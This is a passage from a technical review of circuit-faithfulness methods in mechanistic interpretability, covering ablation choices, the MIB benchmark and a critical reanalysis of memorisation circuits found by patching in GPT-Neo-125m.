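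Errors on real tokens are not independent. If a model recites 90% of passages perfectly and gets every token of the others wrong, its accuracy per token and its rate of exact matches are both 90%. Errors tend to cluster when a model generates freely, because each wrong token becomes part of the context for the next one. The 0.5% is therefore an illustration of the effect rather than a prediction. It doesn't apply to the accuracies from GPT-Neo-125m, which count single next tokens.

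### How the ablation method changes the score

Even with a fixed metric, the score depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- the level of detail, such as whole layers, attention heads or neurons
- the type of component, meaning a node, an edge or a complete path
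- the replacement value, such as zero, a mean or the activation on another prompt
- the token positions
- the direction, meaning corrupted activations in a clean run or the reverse
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then retested the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, a simple ratio that doesn't subtract a corrupted baseline. To get this figure, they had replaced the outputs of nodes outside the circuit with averages over prompts containing three different names, and had treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues changed these choices as follows:

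| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of a mean | Lower, but not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions and ablate at all of them | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to obtain the mean | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

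Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit exactly as its discoverers had described it, as a set of edges at particular positions, the median score was well over 100%.

The order of averaging matters because some prompts have a very small logit difference in the full model. Suppose the full model has differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.65/2.05 = 80%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. On real prompts, a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. So a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

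Miller and colleagues point out that the direction of patching affects where the clean signal can travel. If a researcher restores a head's output in a corrupted run, every later component receives the clean signal, including those connected to the head by edges outside the circuit. If the researcher instead starts from a clean run and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit. Both experiments are supposed to show that the circuit is sufficient, but restoring whole nodes is the more lenient test.

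The choice of replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the true algorithm is known. One of them calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The first attention head it uses needs only token positions from the input, which are the same for every prompt. Patching the edge from the input to this head with another prompt's activation therefore changes nothing, which excludes the edge from the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys the positions and so includes it. Three search algorithms that patch from other prompts had seemed to miss parts of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the true circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation.

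### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that ablation can do. Deletion removes information about the input that later components use, and only this damage measures what the ablated component contributed. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

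To minimise spoofing, they replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal prediction on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is the prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The best constant, $a^*$, is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than $a^*$, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it might produce, and the best constant does no more damage than that average.

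For the median component of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as substituting an activation from a random prompt of the same task. Most of the damage under those three methods was therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as substituting an activation from a matched prompt, which differs only in its names. The difference between optimal ablation and matched prompts was larger for whole circuits.

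Removal experiments that use zeros or means are therefore likely to overstate what a circuit contributes, which widens the gap with restoration. Optimal ablation can also narrow the gap by improving restoration results, since a circuit performs better when the components around it are set to harmless values. Li and Janson found smaller circuits with lower loss this way. But for memorisation, the method needs a varied set of passages, because with only one prompt the best constant is the component's normal output, and ablating the component changes nothing.

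### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers have so many choices in how they measure faithfulness that scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes the prompts, the corrupted version of each prompt and the metric. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The metric is the difference between the logits of the clean and corrupted answers.

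The benchmark scores a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model. If $F(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Both measure the circuit's behaviour while everything else in the model is corrupted. The benchmark's circuit track doesn't test what happens when the circuit is removed.

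EAP-IG did best on average in the original results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which combining several methods raised CPR for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small from 1.85, the EAP-IG result, to 2.43. By September 2026, the leading method was the one introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). It learns to rank components by repeatedly choosing a random circuit size and training the top-ranked components to preserve the behaviour at that size. Its average score was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

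A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. Higher values mean that circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when they leave out components that work against it. Arora and colleagues note that very high faithfulness at some sizes can offset low faithfulness at others, and that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

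Matryoshka attribution, the benchmark's leader, loses its advantage under CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared its published circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task. The sum of 1 − CMD, which cannot exceed 12, was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution. In a separate comparison using only attention heads, Matryoshka attribution was more faithful in 8 of 15 cases, while JuntaLearner had the higher removal score in 12. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since Matryoshka attribution corrupts everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner corrupts the circuit itself. The test a method optimises for can therefore affect which circuit it selects.

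### Animacy circuits in four models

A study from July 2026 shows that a large gap can remain even when the metric is a logit difference. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used pairs such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They subtracted the average logit of more than 400 inanimate nouns from that of a similar number of nouns for people. After ranking edges with EAP-IG, they removed the top 20 from the clean run, and separately looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85:

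| Model | Faithfulness left after removing 20 edges | Edges in the sufficient circuit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 1,342 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 16,806 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 4,992 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 12,017 |

The sufficient circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Removing 20 lower-ranked edges did far less damage, and faithfulness stayed at 0.58 or above in every case. The thresholds that distort accuracy cannot explain these results, but a better search might find smaller sufficient circuits.

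The position of the important edges suggests a reason. One of the strongest edges runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which helps prepare information about the verb. That layer contributes little directly to the final preference, most of which comes from later MLP layers. The edge may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, like one input of an AND gate.

Punzo and colleagues also looked for backup circuits by removing the 20 edges and repeating the search. In every model, the best circuit they found had a faithfulness of at most 0.056. This adds little to the first result, because removing those edges had already disabled the behaviour in the whole remaining model.

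When names of people, places and organisations replaced the nouns, faithfulness and accuracy diverged. A circuit of 1,358 edges in Llama had a faithfulness of 0.968 but an accuracy of only 81%, the share of pairs in which it preferred the right kind of name on both prompts. A larger circuit reached 95% accuracy, but its faithfulness was 1.54, so it exaggerated the model's preference by about half.

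## Patching memorisation circuits in both directions in GPT-Neo

Lasy and colleagues concluded that preventing memorisation in GPT-Neo-125m is easier than inducing it. In most of their comparisons, they judged a patch by its effect on the token it was meant to displace from first place. They also recorded the effect on the intended replacement. On Wikipedia text, patching in either direction displaced the old token almost completely but only partly brought in the new one, so the difference is mainly between suppressing one token and promoting another.

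### Finding where the model leaves a passage

Lasy and colleagues chose the same model, and the same split into 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation, as Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They took about 16 million passages from the Wikipedia part of the Pile and gave each a memorisation score:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(x_i = y_i)$$

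Here $x_i$ is the token the model generates, $y_i$ is the token in the training text, and $n$ is 50. They kept only passages with a score of exactly 1, which left 4,047, or about one in 4,000.

To compare recitation with its absence, they needed a point where the model could either recite the passage or write something else, so they shortened each prompt until the model's continuation no longer resembled the original. They measured resemblance with BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1, and used a threshold of 0.3 so that a small deviation wouldn't count as leaving the passage. For example, one passage describes Franz Beckert, who competed at the 1936 Olympics. The training text continues with the references and the category "1907 births", but with the shortened prompt, the model wrote that Beckert was born in Berlin.

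### Two ways of pairing prompts

In the Branch Comparison data, both prompts start with the same shortened passage and differ only in the token that follows it. The clean prompt adds the next token of the training text, and the corrupted prompt adds the token the model gave a higher probability. In one pair, the passage introduces a Polish weightlifter called Marek. If a full stop comes next, the model continues with the memorised token, "He", as the training text does. If "who" comes next, it continues with the diverging token, "competed". Only the clean run recites the training text, so noising tests removal and denoising tests restoration, as usual.

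These pairs may be weaker evidence about memorisation than they seem. The two prompts differ only in the last token, so patching can detect only the effects of that token and whatever the model derives from it. "He" is natural after a full stop, as is "competed" after "Polish weightlifter who". In another pair, the memorised token is "hockey" after "Pakistani field". A model that had never seen these biographies might make the same predictions. Running the experiment on unseen biographies would show how much of the effect comes from ordinary grammar and word association, but Lasy and colleagues did not include this control.

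The Memorization Decision data concern the step before, when the model either continues the memorised passage or departs from it. The clean prompt is the shortened passage. After "is a South Korean fencer", in a passage about Kim Woon-sung, the model predicts "who", but the training text has a full stop. The corrupted prompt comes from a different passage that the model has not memorised, but it leads the model to predict the token that comes next in the memorised passage. Here, it describes a South Korean sprinter, and the model predicts a full stop. The researchers used the model's own embeddings to find the closest match, so that the two prompts in each pair would be similar in meaning.

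In the decision data, the corrupted run yields the memorised token and the clean run yields the diverging one, which reverses their usual roles. Noising therefore promotes the memorised token, and denoising suppresses it. The paper describes denoising on these data as inducing memorisation in one passage but as removing it in a summary table.

The corrupted run produces a full stop after a sentence about a sprinter because a full stop fits there, so it isn't reproducing memorised text either. Patching its activations into the fencer's passage may transfer a signal to end the sentence rather than any memory of the fencer. A single token can still matter a great deal, because once the memorised token is in the prompt, as in the clean branch prompts, the model predicts the next one correctly in 97.4% of cases. But the patching experiments scored only one token at a time, so they do not show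 whether a patched model would go on to reproduce the rest of the memorised text.

Stoehr and colleagues paired the prompt of each memorised paragraph with a copy that differed by one random token. In one paragraph, replacing "email" shortened the exact match by 45 tokens, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. For 50 paragraphs, they patched activations at the altered position in both directions between the two prompts. This identified different components from their gradient analysis, which had singled out head 2 in layer 1.

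Stoehr and colleagues also found that memorised paragraphs withstood such changes better than non-memorised ones. Lasy and colleagues think this contradicts their own result, and suggest that an easily disrupted trigger may control a more robust store. The two findings are compatible even without that hypothesis, because Stoehr and colleagues compared memorised with non-memorised text, while Lasy and colleagues compared two directions of patching.

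### Circuit sizes

For each task, Lasy and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG and used binary search to find the smallest circuit with faithfulness of at least 0.85. In their noising experiments, "faithfulness" measures how far patching moves the model's score towards the corrupted score, so it is the removal score.

| Data | Direction | Score used to judge the circuit | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
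| Decision | Noising | Logit difference, memorised minus diverging | 141 or 332 |
| Decision | Noising | Logit of memorised token | 1,923 or 3,769 |
| Decision | Denoising | Logit of diverging token | 1,923 or 5,614 |
| Branch | Noising | Logit of memorised token | 78 |
| Branch | Noising | Accuracy on memorised token | 14 |
| Branch | Denoising | Logit of memorised token | 141 |
| Branch | Denoising | Accuracy on diverging token | 14 |

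The table gives two sizes where the researchers ranked the edges with two different loss functions. Some sizes recur, probably because the binary search tried the same numbers of edges each time, so small differences in size mean little.

On the decision data, 141 edges are enough for noising when it is scored by logit difference, while denoising, scored by a single logit, needs between 1,923 and 5,614. Most of this gap comes from the difference in scoring. A patch can improve the logit difference just by lowering the diverging token's logit, but the single-logit scores require it to raise a particular token's logit. Noising needs 1,923 or 3,769 edges when it also has to raise a single logit. With the memorised token's logit as the loss function, both directions need 1,923. The researchers did not report a denoising circuit scored by logit difference.

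The branch data allow a fairer comparison because both directions use the memorised token's logit. Noising needs 78 edges to remove 96% of the effect, and denoising needs 141 to restore 95% of it, which is some evidence that restoration is harder. However, those 141 edges are only 0.43% of the model's edges, so a small circuit does not always fall far short in restoration.

Lasy and colleagues were themselves sceptical of the 14-edge circuit. It contains only 0.04% of the edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% on much simpler tasks. Random sets of edges had a faithfulness close to zero, so not just any 14 edges would work. Lasy and colleagues considered circuits with more than about 5% of the edges too noisy to verify, so they did not further test the circuits that denoising found on the decision data.

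### Transfer from one task to the other

Circuits from the decision data worked well on the branch data, with a faithfulness of 1.00 for noising and 0.99 for denoising at 141 edges, and 1.00 for both at 332 edges. Circuits from the branch data did much worse on the decision data. With 14, 78 and 141 edges, their faithfulness was 0.41, 0.59 and 0.73 for noising, and it never exceeded 0.53 for denoising. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits which start a recitation can also maintain it, but not the other way round.

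These scores do not measure the same thing. On the branch data, they record how completely a patch displaces the old token from first place. On the decision data, the noising score is a logit difference, and the denoising score is the logit of the token that should come in. If the logit difference is used for both directions on the decision data, denoising no longer does worse:

| Branch circuit | Direction | Share of logit difference shifted | Log probability of promoted token: unpatched → patched (target) |
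|---|---|---|---|
| 14 edges | Noising | 41% | −6.9 → −20.8 (−5.1) |
| 78 edges | Noising | 59% | −6.9 → −10.6 (−5.1) |
| 141 edges | Noising | 73% | −6.9 → −8.7 (−5.1) |
| 14 edges | Denoising | 78% | −9.4 → −20.9 (−5.6) |
| 78 edges | Denoising | 100% | −9.4 → −11.0 (−5.6) |
| 141 edges | Denoising | 95% | −9.4 → −9.4 (−5.6) |

The paper does not report the denoising percentages or the log probabilities of the memorised token, but both can be calculated from its figures. The log probabilities of two tokens differ by exactly their logit difference, so that difference and one token's log probability give the other's. The paper's averages look oddly low for tokens that are supposed to be the model's top predictions, so the changes are more informative than the values.

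Patching the circuit never made the promoted token more likely. With 14 edges, noising shifted the logit difference 41% of the way towards the memorised token while making that token far less probable. Both tokens became less likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary, but the diverging token fell further. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model can produce this kind of false positive. The paper reports a denoising faithfulness of 0.38 for the 14-edge circuit, but the value calculated from the logits is about −0.37, because the diverging token's logit fell from 9.40 to 8.06 when it should have risen to 13.02.

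The failure to transfer is therefore real, and in both directions it is a failure to promote the memorised token. It is less clear that the two tasks use separate mechanisms for starting and continuing a recitation, because the 141-edge decision circuit may also be weak at promotion on its own data. Lasy and colleagues selected that circuit for its effect on the logit difference. With the same loss function, they needed 3,769 edges to raise the memorised token's logit by at least 85% of the full amount.

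The tasks also differ in difficulty. Branch pairs differ in one token at the end of the prompt, while decision pairs are two different passages whose final tokens usually differ too. A circuit found on the harder decision pairs might transfer to branch pairs only because it includes the route that carries information about the last token. That would explain the one-way transfer without a memorisation trigger playing any special role.

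### Suppression and promotion in the same runs

On the branch data, removal always suppresses the memorised token and restoration always promotes it. Accuracy on this token therefore cannot show whether removal is easier than restoration or suppression is easier than promotion. The diverging token can separate these explanations because removal should promote it and restoration should suppress it.

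Lasy and colleagues report accuracies for both tokens when they apply the decision circuits to the branch data. The last two columns of the next table, which are not in the paper, give each change as a fraction of the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

| Run | Memorised token first | Diverging token first | Old token suppressed | New token promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unpatched | 97.4% | 12.7% | – | – |
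| Corrupted, unpatched | 13.3% | 94.5% | – | – |
| Noising, 141 edges | 12.9% | 61.4% | 100% | 60% |
| Denoising, 141 edges | 68.9% | 13.8% | 99% | 66% |
| Noising, 332 edges | 12.9% | 77.7% | 100% | 79% |
| Denoising, 332 edges | 88.0% | 13.1% | 100% | 89% |

Noising 141 edges raised accuracy on the diverging token from 12.7% to 61.4%, while corrupting the whole model raised it to 94.5%. Noising those edges therefore produced 60% of the full increase (48.7 of 81.8 percentage points).

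The two directions are practically equal at suppression. At promotion, restoration does slightly better than removal, by 6 points with the smaller circuit and 10 with the larger one. The large differences are all between the last two columns. So in these data, the hard part is promoting a particular token, whichever direction the patch goes.

The sign of the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model also depends on the metric. Removing the 141 edges lowers accuracy on the memorised token by 84.4 points, and restoring them raises it by 55.6, so the interaction is +28.8 points. By this measure, the circuit seems to lack something it needs, like one input of an AND gate. If the metric is instead how often the diverging token is kept out of first place, removal lowers the score by 48.7 points and restoration raises it by 80.7, so the interaction is −32.0. The circuit then seems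 to have a backup, like one input of an OR gate. Both results come from the same patched runs, so the sign is weak evidence of how the circuit is wired.

A simple explanation is that accuracy treats the two tasks unequally. Almost any disturbance can knock a token out of first place, because only one of about 50,000 others has to overtake it, but a token gains first place only by beating all of them. In some cases, the patch displaced one token without putting the other in first place. With the same 141 edges, at least 25.7% of predictions after noising and at least 17.3% after denoising were neither the memorised nor the diverging token.

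Promotion improved in both directions with the larger circuit, which suggests that the smaller one lacked relevant edges. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers ranked the two circuits' edges with different loss functions.

The results do not rule out a real difference between removal and restoration. The branch circuits judged by the memorised token's logit still needed 141 edges for restoration and 78 for removal. The accuracies also come from circuits found on the decision data. For the 14-edge branch circuit on Wikipedia text, Lasy and colleagues report only the displaced token's accuracy, which fell to 11.3% with noising and 8.5% with denoising, so we don't know how well the circuit promotes the replacement token. The circuit's accuracies on web pages also compare suppression with promotion.

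### Zero and mean ablation

Lasy and colleagues also checked whether the circuits still worked without the specially constructed prompt pairs. They replaced the activations with zeros, means over the clean prompts, or means over the corrupted prompts. For the decision circuit, the unpatched logit difference was −1.36 and the target was 4.32. Patching from the paired prompt raised it to 4.10, zero ablation to 1.04, and the two means to 2.36 and 2.22. The paired prompt thus produced 96% of the intended shift, and the alternatives produced between 42% and 65%.

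This is partly to be expected. As Miller and colleagues point out, mean ablation removes only what varies across the data set and keeps what all the prompts share. The mean does not push the model towards any particular token. Noising on the decision data is supposed to do that, so replacing the paired activations with a mean removes the signal the experiment was meant to transfer.

The denoising results for the same circuit are hard to interpret. The patch was supposed to raise the diverging-token logit from 9.4, its value in the unpatched corrupted run, to 13.0. The paper reports that even the usual patching lowered it to 7.6, while zero ablation gave 10.7 and the mean ablations gave about −1. The text refers to a different logit from the table, so one of the labels may be wrong.

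For the 14-edge branch circuit, zero or mean ablation had a more drastic effect, leaving accuracy between 0% and 0.15% in both directions. This would be a great success by the removal test alone, because zero ablation reduced accuracy on the memorised token from 97.4% to 0%, a removal score of about 116%.

But the ablated model hadn't switched from the memorised path to the diverging one. In the clean run, the accuracies for the memorised and diverging tokens add up to 110%, so the two tokens must be identical in at least 10% of the pairs. A model that had switched paths would still predict the memorised token in those pairs, which helps explain why the corrupted run scores 13.3%. The ablated model's accuracy of zero means that it got even those pairs wrong, so it had most likely stopped making sensible predictions.

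Lasy and colleagues attribute the low accuracies to activations unlike any the model normally processes, and infer that the circuit depends heavily on the paired prompts. Another possible reason is that the 14 edges carry the identity of the last token to the rest of the model, in which case averaging them would ruin predictions on any text, memorised or not. Ablating these edges on unmemorised text would distinguish a memorisation circuit from one that all predictions depend on.

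### Errors in the edge scores

Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that direct activation patching might choose different edges from EAP-IG. Later work gives an idea of how large the errors can be. If a patch changes a component's activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, the output score $M$ changes by

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

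where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. Plain attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, showed that most of the error comes from the second term, and that this term depends on how all the later layers respond to the patch rather than on the curvature at the patched component.

They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of all true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. Integrated gradients reduced it from 18.1% to 3.3% for indirect object identification in GPT-2, but only from 68.7% to 63.9% for factual recall in Pythia-410M. Factual recall is the closest of their tasks to memorisation, so integrated gradients may not help much with memorisation either. However, they integrated along the activations of each attention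 head, whereas EAP-IG interpolates between the input embeddings and scores all edges together, so their figures do not apply directly to EAP-IG.

This kind of error can easily change which components are included in a circuit. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang propose detecting such errors by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first, which takes little compute. For this head, the ratio was 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the scores that were off by more than half, although most of the scores it flagged were not off by that much.

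Whole circuits can be affected too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which tests edges by actually patching them. It reports that in four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges kept 79–99%.

These errors could cause part of the gap between the removal and restoration results. If a search finds only some inputs of an AND gate, the resulting circuit looks necessary but insufficient, even if a complete circuit of modest size exists.

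The circuit found also depends on the choice of passages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled data sets for each of several standard tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Small changes in the data or the settings led to very different circuits. Some of this variation comes from the prompts rather than the approximation, since even exact patching scores for the same edge differed widely from prompt to prompt. Lasy and colleagues report one circuit for each setting, so it is unclear how many of the 14 edges would reappear with another sample of Wikipedia passages.

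These results come from one small model, GPT-Neo-125m, and larger models in the same family memorise more. But the small size makes it practical to score every edge by actual patching. Hanna and colleagues did so in GPT-2 small, which has about as many edges. The same could be done in GPT-Neo-125m with the memorisation data, recording both tokens in both directions.

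## Why restored memorisation transfers poorly between text collections

Lasy and colleagues found their circuits using Wikipedia passages, then tested them on three other parts of the Pile: GitHub code, emails from the energy company Enron, and web pages from Common Crawl. They concluded that preventing memorisation works on all these collections, while success in inducing it depends more on the kind of text. Their figures support only part of this conclusion. On code and web pages, most of the gap between preventing and inducing memorisation comes from comparing the suppression of one token with the promotion of another. A large gap in promotion remains only on emails.

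### Results on code, emails and web pages

Limited computing resources restricted these tests to the Branch Comparison data, in which only the clean run follows the memorised text. The table shows how often each token ranked first, in percent:

| Run | GitHub: memorised | GitHub: diverging | Emails: memorised | Emails: diverging | Web: memorised | Web: diverging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unpatched | 77.6 | 10.9 | 86.4 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 4.8 |
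| Corrupted, unpatched | 9.9 | 85.5 | 19.6 | 79.6 | 5.2 | 82.3 |
| Noising, 14 edges | 10.2 | 36.0 | 20.5 | 60.4 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| Noising, 141 edges | 9.3 | 58.0 | 3.3 | 57.3 | 5.2 | 44.6 |
| Denoising, 14 edges | 31.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 14.8 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Denoising, 141 edges | 50.0 | 10.7 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 47.4 | 7.7 |

On web pages, restoring the 14-edge branch circuit brought accuracy on the memorised token to only 23.8%, but restoring the 141-edge decision circuit brought it to 47.4%. The lower restoration results in the paper's appendix, such as 8.2% on web pages, are accuracies on the diverging token. The paper still describes restoration as highly faithful because it measures restoration by the drop in accuracy on the diverging token, which fell from 82.3% to 8.2%.

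Patching met that standard in all 12 combinations of circuit, collection and direction, achieving at least 95% of the intended suppression. Promotion was much less complete. The next table gives each rise as a share of the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs. For example, restoring 14 edges on web pages achieved (23.8 − 5.2)/(90.5 − 5.2) = 22% of the possible rise.

| Circuit | Collection | Removal promotes diverging token | Restoration promotes memorised token |
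|---|---|---|---|
| 14 edges | Web pages | 17% | 22% |
| 14 edges | GitHub | 34% | 32% |
| 14 edges | Emails | 67% | 5% |
| 141 edges | Web pages | 51% | 49% |
| 141 edges | GitHub | 63% | 59% |
| 141 edges | Emails | 62% | 48% |
| 141 edges | Wikipedia | 60% | 66% |

On web pages and code, removal and restoration differ by at most five percentage points, so the contrast between 4.5% and 23.8% is weak evidence of a general difference between the two. On emails, however, removal with 14 edges achieved 67% of the possible promotion and restoration only 5%. With 141 edges, the gap shrank to 14 percentage points.

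Whether the transfer is poor also depends on how well the circuit does on Wikipedia. For the 14 edges, promotion on Wikipedia is unknown. For the 141 edges, restoration fell from 66% on Wikipedia to 59% on code, 49% on web pages and 48% on emails. Removal changed less, from 60% on Wikipedia to 63% on code, 51% on web pages and 62% on emails. Restoration therefore seems to transfer somewhat worse than removal, but its largest drop is 18 points, and the paper gives no error margins for these figures.

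### Domain-specific triggers

Lasy and colleagues suggest that different kinds of text trigger different mechanisms, all of which look like memorisation in the model's output. If so, a circuit found using Wikipedia text would lack the mechanism the model needs to recite an email.

When the researchers restore a Wikipedia circuit on an email, they take the activations from a run in which the model recites that same email. The Wikipedia data determine only which edges carry those activations. The hypothesis for the poor transfer must therefore be that emails use different edges, not that the patch supplies the wrong memory.

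This fits the 14-edge result on emails, but it doesn't explain why promotion is just as weak on web pages when the token to be promoted is the diverging one, which the model has not taken from the training text. Something other than a memorisation trigger must be weakening promotion there.

A stronger test would compare the Wikipedia circuit with a circuit found on each collection. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made this comparison for other tasks. For two versions $i$ and $j$ of a task, they calculated

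$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on data $D$. A transfer failed if the circuit from $i$ fell short of the native circuit by more than the variation they found when they resampled the test data. Lasy and colleagues measured the equivalent of $f(C_i, D_j)$ but not of $f(C_j, D_j)$. If a circuit of 14 edges found on emails also achieved only 5%, the problem would not be transfer.

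Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of task versions in three models, using circuits with 5% of the edges:

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits often transfer only partly even when the text collection stays the same. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object listed in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own task but 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object, although the prompts had the same format and asked for the same kind of answer. Continuing a repeated sequence, the task researchers use to study induction, was the only task in which circuits transferred both ways between every pair of versions. This may be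 because its three versions were more alike than those of the other tasks.

Rai and colleagues also found that a single circuit can combine several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, their addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and their box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, as good as or better than the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The Wikipedia circuits could be such mixtures, in which case restoring them would recover less memorisation in a collection that relies on a different mix of mechanisms.

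Apparent specificity can also depend on circuit size. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) examined how models recognise relations between statements, such as explanation. The researchers found circuits on one annotated collection, the Penn Discourse Treebank, and applied them to others. On the hardest collection, faithfulness was only 50% with 100 edges. With about 200 edges, the transferred circuits were nearly as faithful as circuits found on the target collections. A researcher testing 14 edges could easily take poor transfer as evidence of a separate mechanism when the circuit only needed more edges.

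### General disruption

Removal might transfer well because it damages predictions of any kind. After 14 edges were noised on web pages, at least 78% of the model's top predictions were neither the memorised nor the diverging token, compared with at least 12% in the unpatched corrupted run. Removal therefore usually led the model to predict some other token, rather than switching it from the training text to its own preferred continuation.

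Removing 141 edges on emails gives further evidence of damage. Accuracy on the memorised token fell to 3.3%, below the 19.6% measured when the whole model is corrupted. The accuracies for the two tokens in the clean run add up to 107%, so the tokens must be identical in at least 7% of the email pairs. The patched model got more than half of those pairs wrong, so it had not simply switched paths.

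Lasy and colleagues ran a control with randomly chosen edges, which had almost no effect. But the model has more than 32,000 edges, and most of them probably matter little to any single prediction, so this control cannot rule out that the circuit's 14 edges are important for language in general. A fairer control would use the 14 edges that matter most for predicting ordinary, unmemorised text.

There is some reason to expect such edges to overlap with a memorisation circuit. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with wrong answers for 5% of the training questions, which the models had to memorise. The circuits for correct reasoning appeared to be subsets of the circuits for memorised answers. Erasing the intermediate step, the identity of Adam's mentor, from the models' internal states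 made the memorised answers less likely too, although a model could in principle retrieve them without that step.

Disrupting a general step can therefore stop recall. These models were trained from scratch on artificial facts and memorised one wrong name per question, so they are only a rough guide to how models recite memorised passages.

General disruption cannot explain the restoration results. It might push the diverging token out of first place, but it would not raise accuracy on the memorised token from 5.2% to 47.4% on web pages. The 141 edges must transmit something that favours the memorised token.

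### Missing parts

Restoration could also be weak because the circuits contain only some inputs of an AND gate. Larger circuits should then restore more. When the circuits grow from 14 to 141 edges, promotion of the memorised token does rise, from 22% to 49% on web pages, from 32% to 59% on code, and from 5% to 48% on emails.

The results on emails fit this explanation best. There, the larger circuit restores far more of the memorised token than the smaller circuit does, but promotes the diverging token slightly less (62% compared with 67%). We would expect this if a few edges are enough to produce the diverging token but the memorised token depends on many.

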